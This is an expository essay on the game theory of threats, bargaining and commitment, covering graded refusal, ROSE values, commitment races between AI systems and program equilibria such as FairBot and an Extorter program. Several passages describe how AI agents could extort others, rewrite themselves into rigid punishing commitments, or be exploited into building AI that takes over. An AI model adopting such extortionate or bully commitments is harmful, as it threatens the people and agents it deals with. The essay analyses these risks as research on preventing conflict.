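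In the experiments, people seem to respond to the proposer's choice as well as to the division. They are much more likely to accept $2 when they know that the experimenter's rules prevented the proposer from offering more. This doesn't show that they are following anything like FDT, because pride or a habit of protecting their reputation could produce similar results.

### Refusing threats some of the time

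The same approach works for ordinary threats, where the fair result is usually that the threatener gets nothing. Suppose he gains *g* if the target pays and loses *k* if she refuses and he carries out the harm. If she pays with probability *p*, his expected profit is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*k*, which is negative when

*p* < *k*/(*g* + *k*).

The mechanical blackmailer has to be just over 99.9% sure of payment, so his target can pay 99.9% of the time and still make the threat unprofitable. If he threatens her by mistake, she loses about $2,000 on average, half from payments and half from the rare refusals, compared with $1,000,000 if she always refused. Paying 99.9% of the time beats always paying as long as the false-alarm rate is below about 50%, whereas the limit for always refusing was 0.1%.

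However, a policy this close to the limit leaves almost no room for error. If the blackmailer slightly overestimates the chance that she will pay, he will threaten her, so the false-alarm rate is likely to rise. She can leave a wider margin by refusing 1% of the time. He would then lose about $9,000 on average by threatening her, and she would lose about $11,000 if he threatened her anyway. Her break-even false-alarm rate would be about 9%.

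The advantage also depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the harm. In the letters game with a binding threat, he profits if the target pays more than one time in six, so she has to pay less often than that. If he would lose nothing, she has to refuse every time. She also needs a source of randomness that he can't predict. If he can predict both her policy and the result of her coin toss, he will threaten her only when she is going to pay.

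Graded refusal partly answers Schwarz's example of the blackmailer who demands $1. If the blackmailer would lose a lot by carrying out the harm, the target nearly always pays the dollar. But her policy occasionally requires her to refuse and accept ruin, which Schwarz would find as absurd as before.

### What the power to harm is worth

The rules so far take the fair result as given. A theory of bargaining should also explain how that result depends on what each side can do to the other. In the best-known theory, the side that can do more harm gets a better deal.

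John Nash's solution of 1950 starts from the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂ that the two sides get if talks fail. It selects the agreement with the largest product of gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂). In "Two-Person Cooperative Games" (1953), Nash let the players choose the disagreement point themselves. Each commits to a threat that takes effect if they fail to agree, and they then bargain in its shadow. If they can pay each other, and the best they can do together is worth *S*, the first player gets

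(*S* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

Each extra dollar of harm she can threaten therefore raises her share by 50 cents, and each dollar it would cost her to carry out the threat lowers her share by 50 cents. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes the same contest in a generalisation called the CoCo value, where each side tries to maximise its own utility minus its opponent's.

Suppose a joint project pays Alice and Bob $50 each if both take part, and nothing otherwise. Without threats, they keep $50 each. Then Alice gets a button that would cost Bob $60 and her $10 if she pressed it. In Nash's model, she never presses it, but the disagreement point becomes −$10 for her and −$60 for him, so she gets (100 − 10 + 60)/2 = $75 and he gets $25. If the button would cost him $1,000 instead, she gets $545, and he pays $445 of his own money.

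ROSE values, which first appeared on LessWrong in 2022, are an attempt to remove this reward. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". The idea is to imagine that one player moves first, against an opponent who simply does what is best for himself. She can pay him just enough to choose the reply that is best for the two of them together. For each move *m*, let *T*(*m*) be the largest combined total they could reach after it, and let *B*(*m*) be the most he could get for himself. The most she can extract is

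*E*₁ = max [*T*(*m*) − *B*(*m*)],

taken over all her moves. His figure, *E*₂, comes from imagining that he moves first. Averaging over who has the first move gives her a ROSE value of

(*S* + *E*₁ − *E*₂)/2.

This is Nash's formula with extractable surplus in place of the disagreement payoffs. Without the button, Alice can take part in the project, which makes the combined total $100 and Bob's own best result $50. Each player can extract $50, so each gets $50. If Alice takes part and also presses the button, the total falls to $30 and Bob's best result falls to −$10, so she can extract only $40. The harm to Bob lowers both figures equally and cancels out, so the amount she can extract falls only by the $10 she spends to press the button. She is therefore better off not pressing it, and the division stays at $50 each however powerful the button is.

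Conditional harm is more of a problem, because ROSE values limit what this kind of threat can earn without reducing it to zero. Suppose Alice builds a device that costs Bob $60 unless he takes part and hands over his $50. The combined total can still be $100, but Bob's best result is now zero, so Alice can extract $100 and her ROSE value rises to $75. A more destructive device would gain her nothing more, whereas in Nash's model her share would keep growing with the harm.

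ROSE values also have an odd consequence for honest trade. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf that he can only sell to Alice or throw away, and all Alice can do is pay him. Throwing it away gains him nothing, so his ROSE value is zero, and Alice can get the loaf by paying him a cent. In effect, his refusal to sell counts as an empty threat, much as it would under the known-refuser test. If his ingredients cost $1, he has to agree a price of at least $1 before he starts baking to avoid a loss.

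Ray and Vohra (2024) give threats another role in bargaining among several people. If a group can threaten to leave and make its own arrangement, the agreement has to give its members enough to stay, but Ray and Vohra don't subtract the value of the threat from everyone's payoffs before dividing the gains. If the agreement already gives the members enough to stay, the threat has no further effect.

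### When people disagree about what is fair

Graded refusal requires the responder to know what is fair. Yudkowsky first proposed a version of the idea in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, where he acknowledged this requirement and assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. Equal shares seem natural when two strangers divide $10, but there is no standard way to compare how much two very different agents value an outcome.

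In his example, two players expect 8 points each if they fail to cooperate. The first player thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks 11 for her and 13 for himself is fair. She shouldn't accept 11 and 13, because that would reward him for a self-serving idea of fairness. But she can accept 10 for herself and 11 for him. He then gets less than the 12 she considers fair for him, so he gains nothing from his view, and both do better than 8. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

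Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, under which each side gets what the *other* considers its fair share. If the proposer thinks a fair split is $6 for himself and $4 for the responder, and she thinks it is $5 each, he gets $5 and she gets $4. They give up only $1, and she does better than under graded refusal. But if he claimed that his fair share was $9, he would still get $5 and she would get only $1. Graded refusal slightly lowers his expected payoff when he exaggerates, and a small penalty may be enough to prevent it.

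Rejection also has to hurt the proposer to work as a penalty. Yudkowsky notes that offering someone a worse deal has no effect if he can get the same deal elsewhere. A proposer with other responders waiting loses very little when one of them rejects him. It also helps if the responder can see clearly what the proposer is claiming. Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022) models a responder who sees the other side's claim only imperfectly. Conflict sometimes occurs in this model even though both players know each other's preferences, and the risk grows as the responder's view of the claim gets noisier.

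*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) raises a more fundamental objection. A policy of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the bargaining problem only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side adjusts to it. The essay gives reasons to doubt both. Capable agents may have learned to bargain against different opponents, and may disagree about what is fair even if they share a decision theory. Like the responder, the other side may also refuse to adjust, because an agent that adapts to every policy it faces is easy to exploit. Two agents with incompatible standards of fairness could then end up fighting.

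An opponent might even refuse a procedure designed to prevent fights. In the essay's example, a well-intentioned AI called Friendly and a hostile one called Clippy could agree to make gradual concessions until their demands meet. Clippy has a reason to decline if it expects Friendly to back down without the agreement, because making conflict less dangerous might encourage Friendly to demand more. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if Clippy had declined.

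These objections don't make graded refusal a bad policy. It still loses less to a stubborn opponent than always refusing does, and it gives opponents less reason to be stubborn than always accepting does. But the right response to stubbornness depends on where it came from. *Ultimatum game* considers a robot whose code rejects any offer below $9. If someone designed it that way, a proposer should offer it $9 no more than about 55% of the time, because otherwise others would build robots like it. If a field yields an "unfair" amount of grain, however, the farmer should take all he can get, because nobody set the yield in the hope that he would accept it.

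## When the threatener commits as well

The argument for refusing has so far assumed that the threatener's policy is fixed. The mechanical blackmailer and the researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's virus story both look for targets who will pay and leave the rest alone. But a threatener who can commit to publishing after a refusal may also be able to commit to threatening even people who would refuse. If targets would respond to that commitment by paying, he has a reason to make it.

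### A game between policies

In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer demands $1,000, and publication costs each side $1,000,000. Suppose he predicts the target perfectly and both choose policies. Her policy is either to pay or to refuse. His is to threaten no one, to threaten only the targets he expects to pay, or to threaten everyone and publish whenever someone refuses. The table gives his payoff first and hers second.

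| Threatener's policy | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Never threaten | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| Threaten only predicted payers | +$1,000, −$1,000 | $0, $0 |
| Threaten everyone | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

If he threatens only payers and she refuses, neither can gain by changing policy alone. She would lose $1,000 by becoming a payer, and he would lose $1,000,000 by threatening everyone. This is a Nash equilibrium, but so is the outcome in which he threatens everyone and she pays. In that case she would lose another $999,000 by refusing, and he is already earning as much as he can. (Never threatening and refusing also form an equilibrium, in which nobody gains or loses anything.)

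Weak dominance gives a reason to expect the equilibrium that is better for her. One policy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Threatening only payers weakly dominates both of his other policies, because if she is a payer it earns him $1,000 more than never threatening, and if she is a refuser it saves him $1,000,000 compared with threatening everyone. If they choose independently and he thinks she could be either, he should threaten only payers. She can work this out, so she refuses.

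This reason is weaker when refusers are rare. If he thinks only one target in a million would refuse, threatening everyone costs him just $1 more per target than threatening only those who would pay, and predicting who would pay might cost more than that.

The dominance argument fails completely if she sees his policy before she chooses hers. If she sees that he threatens only payers, she refuses and he gets nothing. If she sees that he has irrevocably bound himself to threaten everyone, she pays, because she would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. A dominated policy can therefore be his best choice, because it changes what she does. If he sees her policy first, and she has bound herself to refuse, he leaves her alone. Each wants to make the commitment that the other reacts to, but if both bind themselves without seeing the other's policy, each loses $1,000,000.

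In Parfit's story about the island and the bomb, the enslaved man frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Parfit remarks that this works only because the bomb's owner foolishly hadn't threatened to disregard such a change.

### Threatening a few refusers on purpose

A blackmailer who always threatens payers can make paying the better policy by deliberately threatening refusers slightly more often than the break-even rate, *c*/*L* (the demand as a fraction of the harm). With the standard numbers, that rate is 0.1%. If he threatens 0.11% of refusers, a refuser loses $1,100 on average and a payer loses $1,000.

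This is much cheaper for him than threatening everyone. Suppose that a share *s* of the people who would otherwise refuse switch to paying when they learn of his policy. He gains *c* from each of them. Each of the others costs him *qk* on average, where *q* is the deliberate false-alarm rate and *k* is what he loses by carrying out the harm. The attack is profitable when

*sc* > (1 − *s*)*qk*.

If he sets *q* as low as he can, at almost exactly *c*/*L*, this becomes

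*s* > *k*/(*k* + *L*).

The size of the demand doesn't affect the result. With a larger demand, the threatener gets more from those who switch, but he also has to threaten more refusers to make them switch.

| Case | Share of refusers he must threaten | Share who must switch for a profit | Share who must switch if he threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
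| Counterfactual blackmail | 66.7% | 50% | 60% |
| Alice's button | 10% | 4.8% | 33.3% |
| The letters game with a binding threat | 20% | 3.8% | 16.7% |

In mechanical blackmail, threatening everyone makes sense only if nearly all refusers would give in, but the selective attack makes sense if just over half would. In the letters game, where publication costs the threatener only $200, it is profitable if one in 25 would.

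Graded refusal doesn't help much. If a target pays 99% of the time, the mechanical blackmailer has to threaten about 9% of targets like her, but each threat costs him only about $9,000 on average. So the attack costs him about $820 per target, compared with $1,000 for a target who always refuses.

### Why believe him?

*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes in a survey of commitment devices that a commitment is valuable only if other people believe the person who made it will honour it. This is a problem for the blackmailer, because he would prefer to announce the attack and then quietly leave refusers alone. Each time he threatens someone he knows will refuse, he loses $1,000,000 and collects nothing.

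His record wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose a target knows what happened to 10,000 earlier refusers. She would expect him to have threatened about 11 of them if his false-alarm rate were 0.11%, and about nine if it were 0.09%. Chance alone commonly changes these counts by about three, so she can't tell whether his rate is above or below the break-even rate of 0.1%.

She could learn more by inspecting whatever makes his decisions, such as a program that draws a random number and threatens a refuser when the number is low enough. But *Conditional Recall* points out that inspection fails if she can't see all of the code, or if its owner can change it after she has looked. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that people will have reasons to build AI systems that can make credible commitments, and calls this ability "dual-use". A system that can prove it will erase private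 information is easier to trust, but similar abilities could also help with extortion.

The blackmailer might also pretend that his deliberate false alarms are mistakes. If he really misjudges 0.11% of refusers, his errors don't depend on how targets respond to them, and paying is the better policy. So he has a reason to pose as a worse predictor than he is, or to avoid improving. A target needs to know why he threatens refusers as well as how often.

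If he uses deliberate false alarms only because they make people like her pay, she can remove his reason by ignoring them. She chooses her policy as if they didn't exist, and so she refuses. If he foresees this, he drops the attack, because it would cost him $1,100 on average and bring in nothing. If he goes ahead anyway, ignoring him costs her only $100 more on average than paying would. But if he has already committed to threatening everyone and she ignores that too, she loses $999,000 more than someone who pays.

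The threatener could then bind himself to threaten even targets who ignore his commitments, and the target could bind herself to ignore that too, so adding another level of commitment doesn't decide who gives way. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes formal games in which players first make commitments and then act. When players can make their commitments depend on each other's, the set of possible commitments is recursive and potentially infinite.

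### Commitment races

In a commitment race, each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how these races arise between agents who judge acts only by their expected consequences and ignore how they came to face their options. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

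His simplest example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, she loses 10 points and the other gains 10. If both swerve, neither gains or loses points, and if both go straight, they crash and lose 100 each. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver's best response is to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

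Committing to resist bullies can also lead to disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

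The two standards can conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units of a resource to divide, and neither gets anything unless they agree. Each unit is worth one point to Alice and two to Bob, but Bob can't use more than 50.

| Standard | Alice's units | Bob's units | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

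If Alice follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and Bob follows Nash, they claim 116.7 units between them, and each sees the other as a bully, though neither has tried to exploit anyone. If they swapped standards, they would claim only 83.3 units and have no reason to fight.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may make their most important commitments before they are wise enough to make them well, because they have to weigh the value of thinking longer against the advantage of committing sooner. Two such agents would be better off if both waited until they understood more, but each does better by committing early.

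Kokotajlo gives several reasons why this could be a bigger problem for AI systems than for people. Someone who swears revenge can change his mind, but an AI system might be able to commit itself just by altering its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify more work on preventing disastrous commitments, but he doesn't claim that they are the likely outcome.

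### What it means to be first

In a commitment race, the first agent to commit is the one whose commitment the other takes into account, regardless of clock time. Kokotajlo explains that each agent makes choices on its own subjective timeline while learning about the other, and adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far.

Suppose a target chooses her policy on Monday and a threatener chooses his on Friday. On Monday, she works out that he will bind himself to threaten everyone regardless of what she does, so she decides to pay. His choice was logically first, even though he made it later, because hers depended on it. If she had decided to refuse without considering what he would do, and he had worked this out before choosing, her choice would have been logically first. She can gain the same advantage even if she decides after he does, as long as he predicts her choice and she doesn't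 adapt to his.

An ordinary signal, such as throwing out the steering wheel in a game of Chicken, works only if the other driver sees it, and she can protect herself by wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is also a kind of commitment, since the driver must then act on what she already believes. It also doesn't stop the other driver from seeing or simulating her. If both drivers put on blindfolds because they expect the other to be cautious, they can still crash.

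Oddly, thinking can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage. The researcher Martín Soto has pointed out that an agent can be influenced by an opponent's commitment without observing it. Even a rough guess about the opponent's incentives gives the agent some information about what the opponent will do, and the agent may give way in response. An agent that worries about this has a reason to commit before it has thought very much, and in the extreme case the side that knows less wins.

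### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky finds that result hard to believe. In a reply to Kokotajlo, he argued that commitment races occur only between agents who act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. In the ultimatum game, his graded refusal makes a greedy demand earn slightly less on average than a fair one, and committing to the demand earlier doesn't change this. He expects a correct version of this reasoning to apply to other bargaining problems, and is especially suspicious of any theory in which the side with less computing power wins.

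Kokotajlo largely agrees about agents that deserve to be called rational, but he worries that people might not build such agents. An AI system could learn one of the standard accounts of rational choice early on (CDT, EDT or the game-theoretic advice to make the best response to one's opponent). It might then get caught up in a commitment race before it was sophisticated enough to adopt anything better.

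Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that a good solution exists even in theory. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and thinks others have got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky has said what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even informally. The answer might be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as possible, or that agents mix racing with trade and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

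Kokotajlo is more hopeful than Dai about the practical outcome. An agent gains by committing to threats only if it expects to meet agents who give in. If most agents have learned or evolved ways to resist exploitation, bullying mainly leads to damaging fights. He also points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai finds comparisons with human society less reassuring. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, while a future exploiter might demand that its victims build an AI system that serves the exploiter and let that system take over.

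### Whether updateless choice ends the race

An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it seems able to think for as long as it likes without weakening its position.

Anthony DiGiovanni accepts in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that this could prevent some mistakes. If Alice in the earlier example had simply never heard of Bob's standard of fairness, she could take it into account when they met. But he argues that the incentive to race remains. Two updateless agents each avoid letting their demand depend on the other's, because that would weaken their bargaining position. They are therefore still playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves.

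With the payoffs given earlier, a driver should go straight if she thinks the other is more than 90% likely to swerve. Two updateless drivers who each put that probability at 95% both go straight and crash. Each followed the policy that looked best according to her prior, the beliefs she held before learning anything about the other driver's choice. They might have avoided the crash if they had shared an accurate prior, but being updateless does not ensure that drivers avoid crashing.

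The same can happen in mechanical blackmail. Suppose an updateless target thinks one blackmailer in 2,000 is irrevocably committed to threatening everyone, while the rest threaten only payers. She expects to lose $500 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so she refuses. An updateless blackmailer thinks only one target in 2,000 would refuse if he committed to threatening everyone. He expects to gain about $1,000 from the commitment and lose $500, so he makes it. When they meet, each loses $1,000,000. At least one of them misjudged the other, but checking what the other would do before committing would have meant giving up the advantage each was trying to gain.

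DiGiovanni points out that a threatener who carries out a threat that gains him nothing may be honouring a commitment that was a good bet when he made it. This complicates Yudkowsky's claim that only foolish agents race to commit first. Refusing such a threatener prevents him from profiting at the target's expense, but she still suffers the harm.

Soto describes the problem as a trade-off between learning and bargaining strength. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent should never have to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self must still decide which information its later acts depend on. Letting its choice depend on the opponent's commitment allows the agent to avoid a crash, but the opponent may exploit this, while ignoring the commitment prevents such exploitation but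 risks a crash. The better choice depends on the agent's prior, so agents with different priors may choose differently.

A possible compromise is to be updateless about observations but not about the results of calculations. Such an agent would ignore the arrival of a threat when choosing its policy, but use anything it could work out about the threatener. It would have no reason to stop thinking early. However, if it worked out that a threatener was going to threaten everyone regardless, it would give in, and a threatener who knew this could exploit the agent.

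Greater intelligence may not help either. Soto compares the problem to Go, where a program that improves becomes more likely to beat a human player but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. More capable agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share. An opponent can also reverse Yudkowsky's method by punishing him for holding a different standard of fairness. Yudkowsky would refuse to reward this, and the opponent would suffer as a result. Soto replies that Yudkowsky would suffer too, so it isn't obvious that every capable agent would choose to resist.

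It is also unclear which agents would do better in the long run. An agent that commits aggressively based on its prior beliefs gains a lot if its opponents give in, but may be ruined if they don't. An agent that always adapts avoids ruin but may lose its resources to bullies. Soto doubts that most superintelligent systems would reliably avoid commitment races, though he expects practical measures to help.

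### Committing before looking

The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues instead that agents don't need to rush, because they can think for as long as they like if they commit before simulating each other. The rules they commit to should also prevent small disagreements from turning into disasters.

In the essay's example, two agents divide a pie after each has committed to a claim of 51%. Each agent destroys anything the other takes above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If *x* is the percentage that each finally keeps, then

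*x* = 49 − (51 − *x*)/2,

which gives *x* = 47. They waste 6% of the pie instead of all of it. The second penalty discourages agents from claiming too much in the hope of meeting someone timid.

The rule works much worse for larger disagreements. If both agents claim *a* per cent, and each again tries to limit the other to what its own claim leaves over, they each keep 200 − 3*a* per cent. If both claim 60 per cent, each keeps only 20 per cent, and if both claim two thirds, they destroy the whole pie. The rule therefore depends on the agents already having similar ideas about what is fair.

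The essay's author at first gave the solution a 75% chance of working, worrying that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced. Three days later, the author described a flaw that might be fatal. Suppose an agent adds an exception to its commitment and will give in to anyone who became irrevocably committed without knowing about the exception. This avoids fights with such opponents and can't have encouraged them to commit, since they didn't know about it. But if many agents reason this way, opponents who commit in ignorance do well.

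A reader of the essay replied by suggesting that refusing an irrevocably committed opponent is a response to whoever decided to create it. On this reply, if exploiters hide the origins of most such opponents, other agents will learn to distrust all of them and stop making the exception. This could restore the deterrent, but only if those deciding whether to create such opponents can anticipate the distrust.

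### Delaying when commitments take effect

Another proposal gives agents time to withdraw from commitments that clash. Agents commit through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each commitment was published. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period. Before the period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. An agent that published later may make its decision depend on an earlier agent's decision, but by default the earlier agent may not do the reverse.

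Suppose Alice commits to going straight one second into a game of Chicken, and Bob does the same a second later. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment". Alice keeps hers, so Bob swerves and loses 10 points instead of 100. Another rule lets Alice agree to make her decision depend on a new offer from Bob, so they might both stop, with Alice receiving a small payment.

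The decisions must stay secret until the period ends, because otherwise Alice could prove at once that she would never withdraw, and the race would start again. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. Alice might still get round this by announcing her decision publicly and paying a trusted third party to submit it. She could also make her commitment outside the system. The protocol works only if nearly everyone uses it and can penalise those who don't.

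The protocol protects people from fights more than from extortion. If a blackmailer publishes his commitment to threaten everyone before the target publishes her commitment to refuse, the protocol encourages her to withdraw her commitment and pay. She avoids losing $1,000,000, but he still gets his $1,000. To protect refusers, the protocol would have to reject commitments to threaten them, and its members would have to agree on what counts as a threat.

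Agents can also postpone the hardest decisions. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system could avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it has studied bargaining more generally. DiGiovanni would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable future systems, but first add safeguards to limit the damage if their demands clash. He favours safeguards similar to safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on these improvements in April 2026.

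## Agents that read or simulate each other's code

Two agents who predict each other face a circular problem, because each bases its choice on a forecast of the other's. Program games make it possible to study this exactly. Each player submits a computer program, each program receives the other's source code as input, and the programs then choose the actions. If the players submit *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first player's payoff is

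*u*₁(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)),

where *p*₁(*p*₂) is the action that *p*₁ returns after reading *p*₂. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace the idea back to the 1980s. They suggest that such games could model AI agents, smart contracts or institutions with transparent rules.

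### A program that cooperates with its copies

Consider the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets nothing. Without visible code, defecting is better whatever the other player does. Now suppose both players submit this program, usually called CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
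    if opponent's code is identical to mine: return COOPERATE
    otherwise: return DEFECT
```

Each program finds that the codes match and cooperates, so each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

CliqueBot's cooperation is very fragile. If two programmers write CliqueBot independently and one adds a comment, the source code no longer matches and both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

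A natural improvement is to run the opponent's code to see what it does, regardless of how it is written. But if the opponent's program does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever returns an answer.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid the endless simulation with a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof about its opponent:

```
FairBot(opponent):
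    if arithmetic proves that opponent(FairBot) = COOPERATE: return COOPERATE
    otherwise: return DEFECT
```

Here "arithmetic" means the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs by encoding the programs as numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

It is less obvious what FairBot does against itself. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but a result in mathematical logic from 1955, Löb's theorem, settles the matter. According to the theorem, if the axioms prove "if *C* is provable, then *C* is true", they also prove *C*. Let *C* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. The argument then runs as follows:

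1. If *C* has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes *C* true.
2. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove *C*.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

A real program can't search through every possible proof, but the result also holds for programs that only search proofs up to a fixed length, if the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) verified a version of this result with the proof-checking software Lean.

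Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

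The main practical difficulty is finding the proofs. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

### Cooperation by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld's solution keeps the simulation but makes sure that it ends. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result:

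```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return COOPERATE
    otherwise: return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of ending immediately, so the chain eventually stops. If ε is 1%, the chain takes 100 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate.

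Suppose instead that the opponent cooperates with probability *p*. It receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it can't behave well only when simulated. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and with the payoffs above the opponent expects

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

When ε is 1%, the opponent averages 1.02 points by always defecting and 2 by always cooperating. Cooperation is the opponent's best reply whenever ε is below one half.

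Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, compares GroundedFairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that copies the opponent's previous move. GroundedFairBot copies the opponent's move from an imaginary previous round. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that two players are in a cooperative equilibrium if one submits GroundedFairBot and the other submits a proof-based FairBot.

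With three players, simply simulating everyone else may never end, because each simulation starts 2 − 2ε others on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't produce every outcome possible in program equilibrium.

### How visible code makes extortion possible

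In the prisoner's dilemma, reading each other's code lets both players avoid an outcome neither wants. It can also let one of them extort the other.

The mechanical blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to publish incriminating information, which would cost him and the target $1,000,000 each. Suppose they must act at the same moment, so he can't wait to see whether she pays. The table gives his payoff first.

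| | She pays | She keeps her money |
|---|---|---|
| He stays silent | +$1,000, −$1,000 | $0, $0 |
| He publishes | −$999,000, −$1,001,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

If the agents can't see each other's code, the blackmailer does better by staying silent and the target does better by keeping her money, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium therefore has no extortion.

Visible code adds many more. Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for results showing that a wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium, and Tennenholtz proved one for program games. Players can achieve a set of average payoffs in program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

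- It is feasible, meaning that the players could produce it by choosing their actions, possibly at random but independently of each other.
- It is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible.

(The theorem restricts the programs to avoid cases where they never return an answer.)

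The blackmailer's minimax payoff is $0, since he can always stay silent. The target's is −$1,000,000, because he could publish no matter what she does. Paying him $1,000 leaves her far above this floor, so extortion is an equilibrium outcome, and so is any smaller average payment. In another equilibrium, she always pays and he still publishes one time in a thousand, so she loses $2,000 on average and he gains nothing. If the game allowed larger payments, he could demand any amount up to $1,000,000.

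The outcome without extortion also remains an equilibrium, because Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the ordinary game in which nobody randomises is still an equilibrium when the players submit programs. They also prove that if each player could secretly make a program behave differently without changing what the opponent sees, the only equilibria without randomisation would be the ordinary ones. In this game, then, the blackmailer is vulnerable partly because she can read the target's code.

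### A refuser meets an extorter

Three short programs show how both kinds of equilibrium arise.

```
Refuser(threatener):
    return KEEP

Extorter(target):
    if target(Extorter) = PAY: return SILENT
    otherwise: return PUBLISH

Payer(threatener):
    if threatener(Refuser) = PUBLISH: return PAY
    otherwise: return KEEP
```

Refuser returns KEEP whatever its opponent is. Extorter runs Refuser's code and gets KEEP, so it publishes. Each side loses $1,000,000, even though Extorter predicted the refusal perfectly.

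When Extorter meets Payer, it runs Payer's code. Payer checks what Extorter would do to Refuser. Extorter would publish, so Payer pays, and Extorter gains $1,000 without publishing anything.

He could also submit a program that always stays silent. The payoffs then match those in the earlier game between policies, where he could threaten no one or everyone. Extorter and Payer form an equilibrium, and so do the silent program and Refuser, even if the players may submit any program. The silent program and Payer do not, because he can gain by switching to Extorter.

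Refuser therefore protects the target only if the blackmailer adapts to it. If the two choose their programs independently, the blackmailer may submit Extorter in the hope that the target has submitted Payer, as in the commitment races described earlier.

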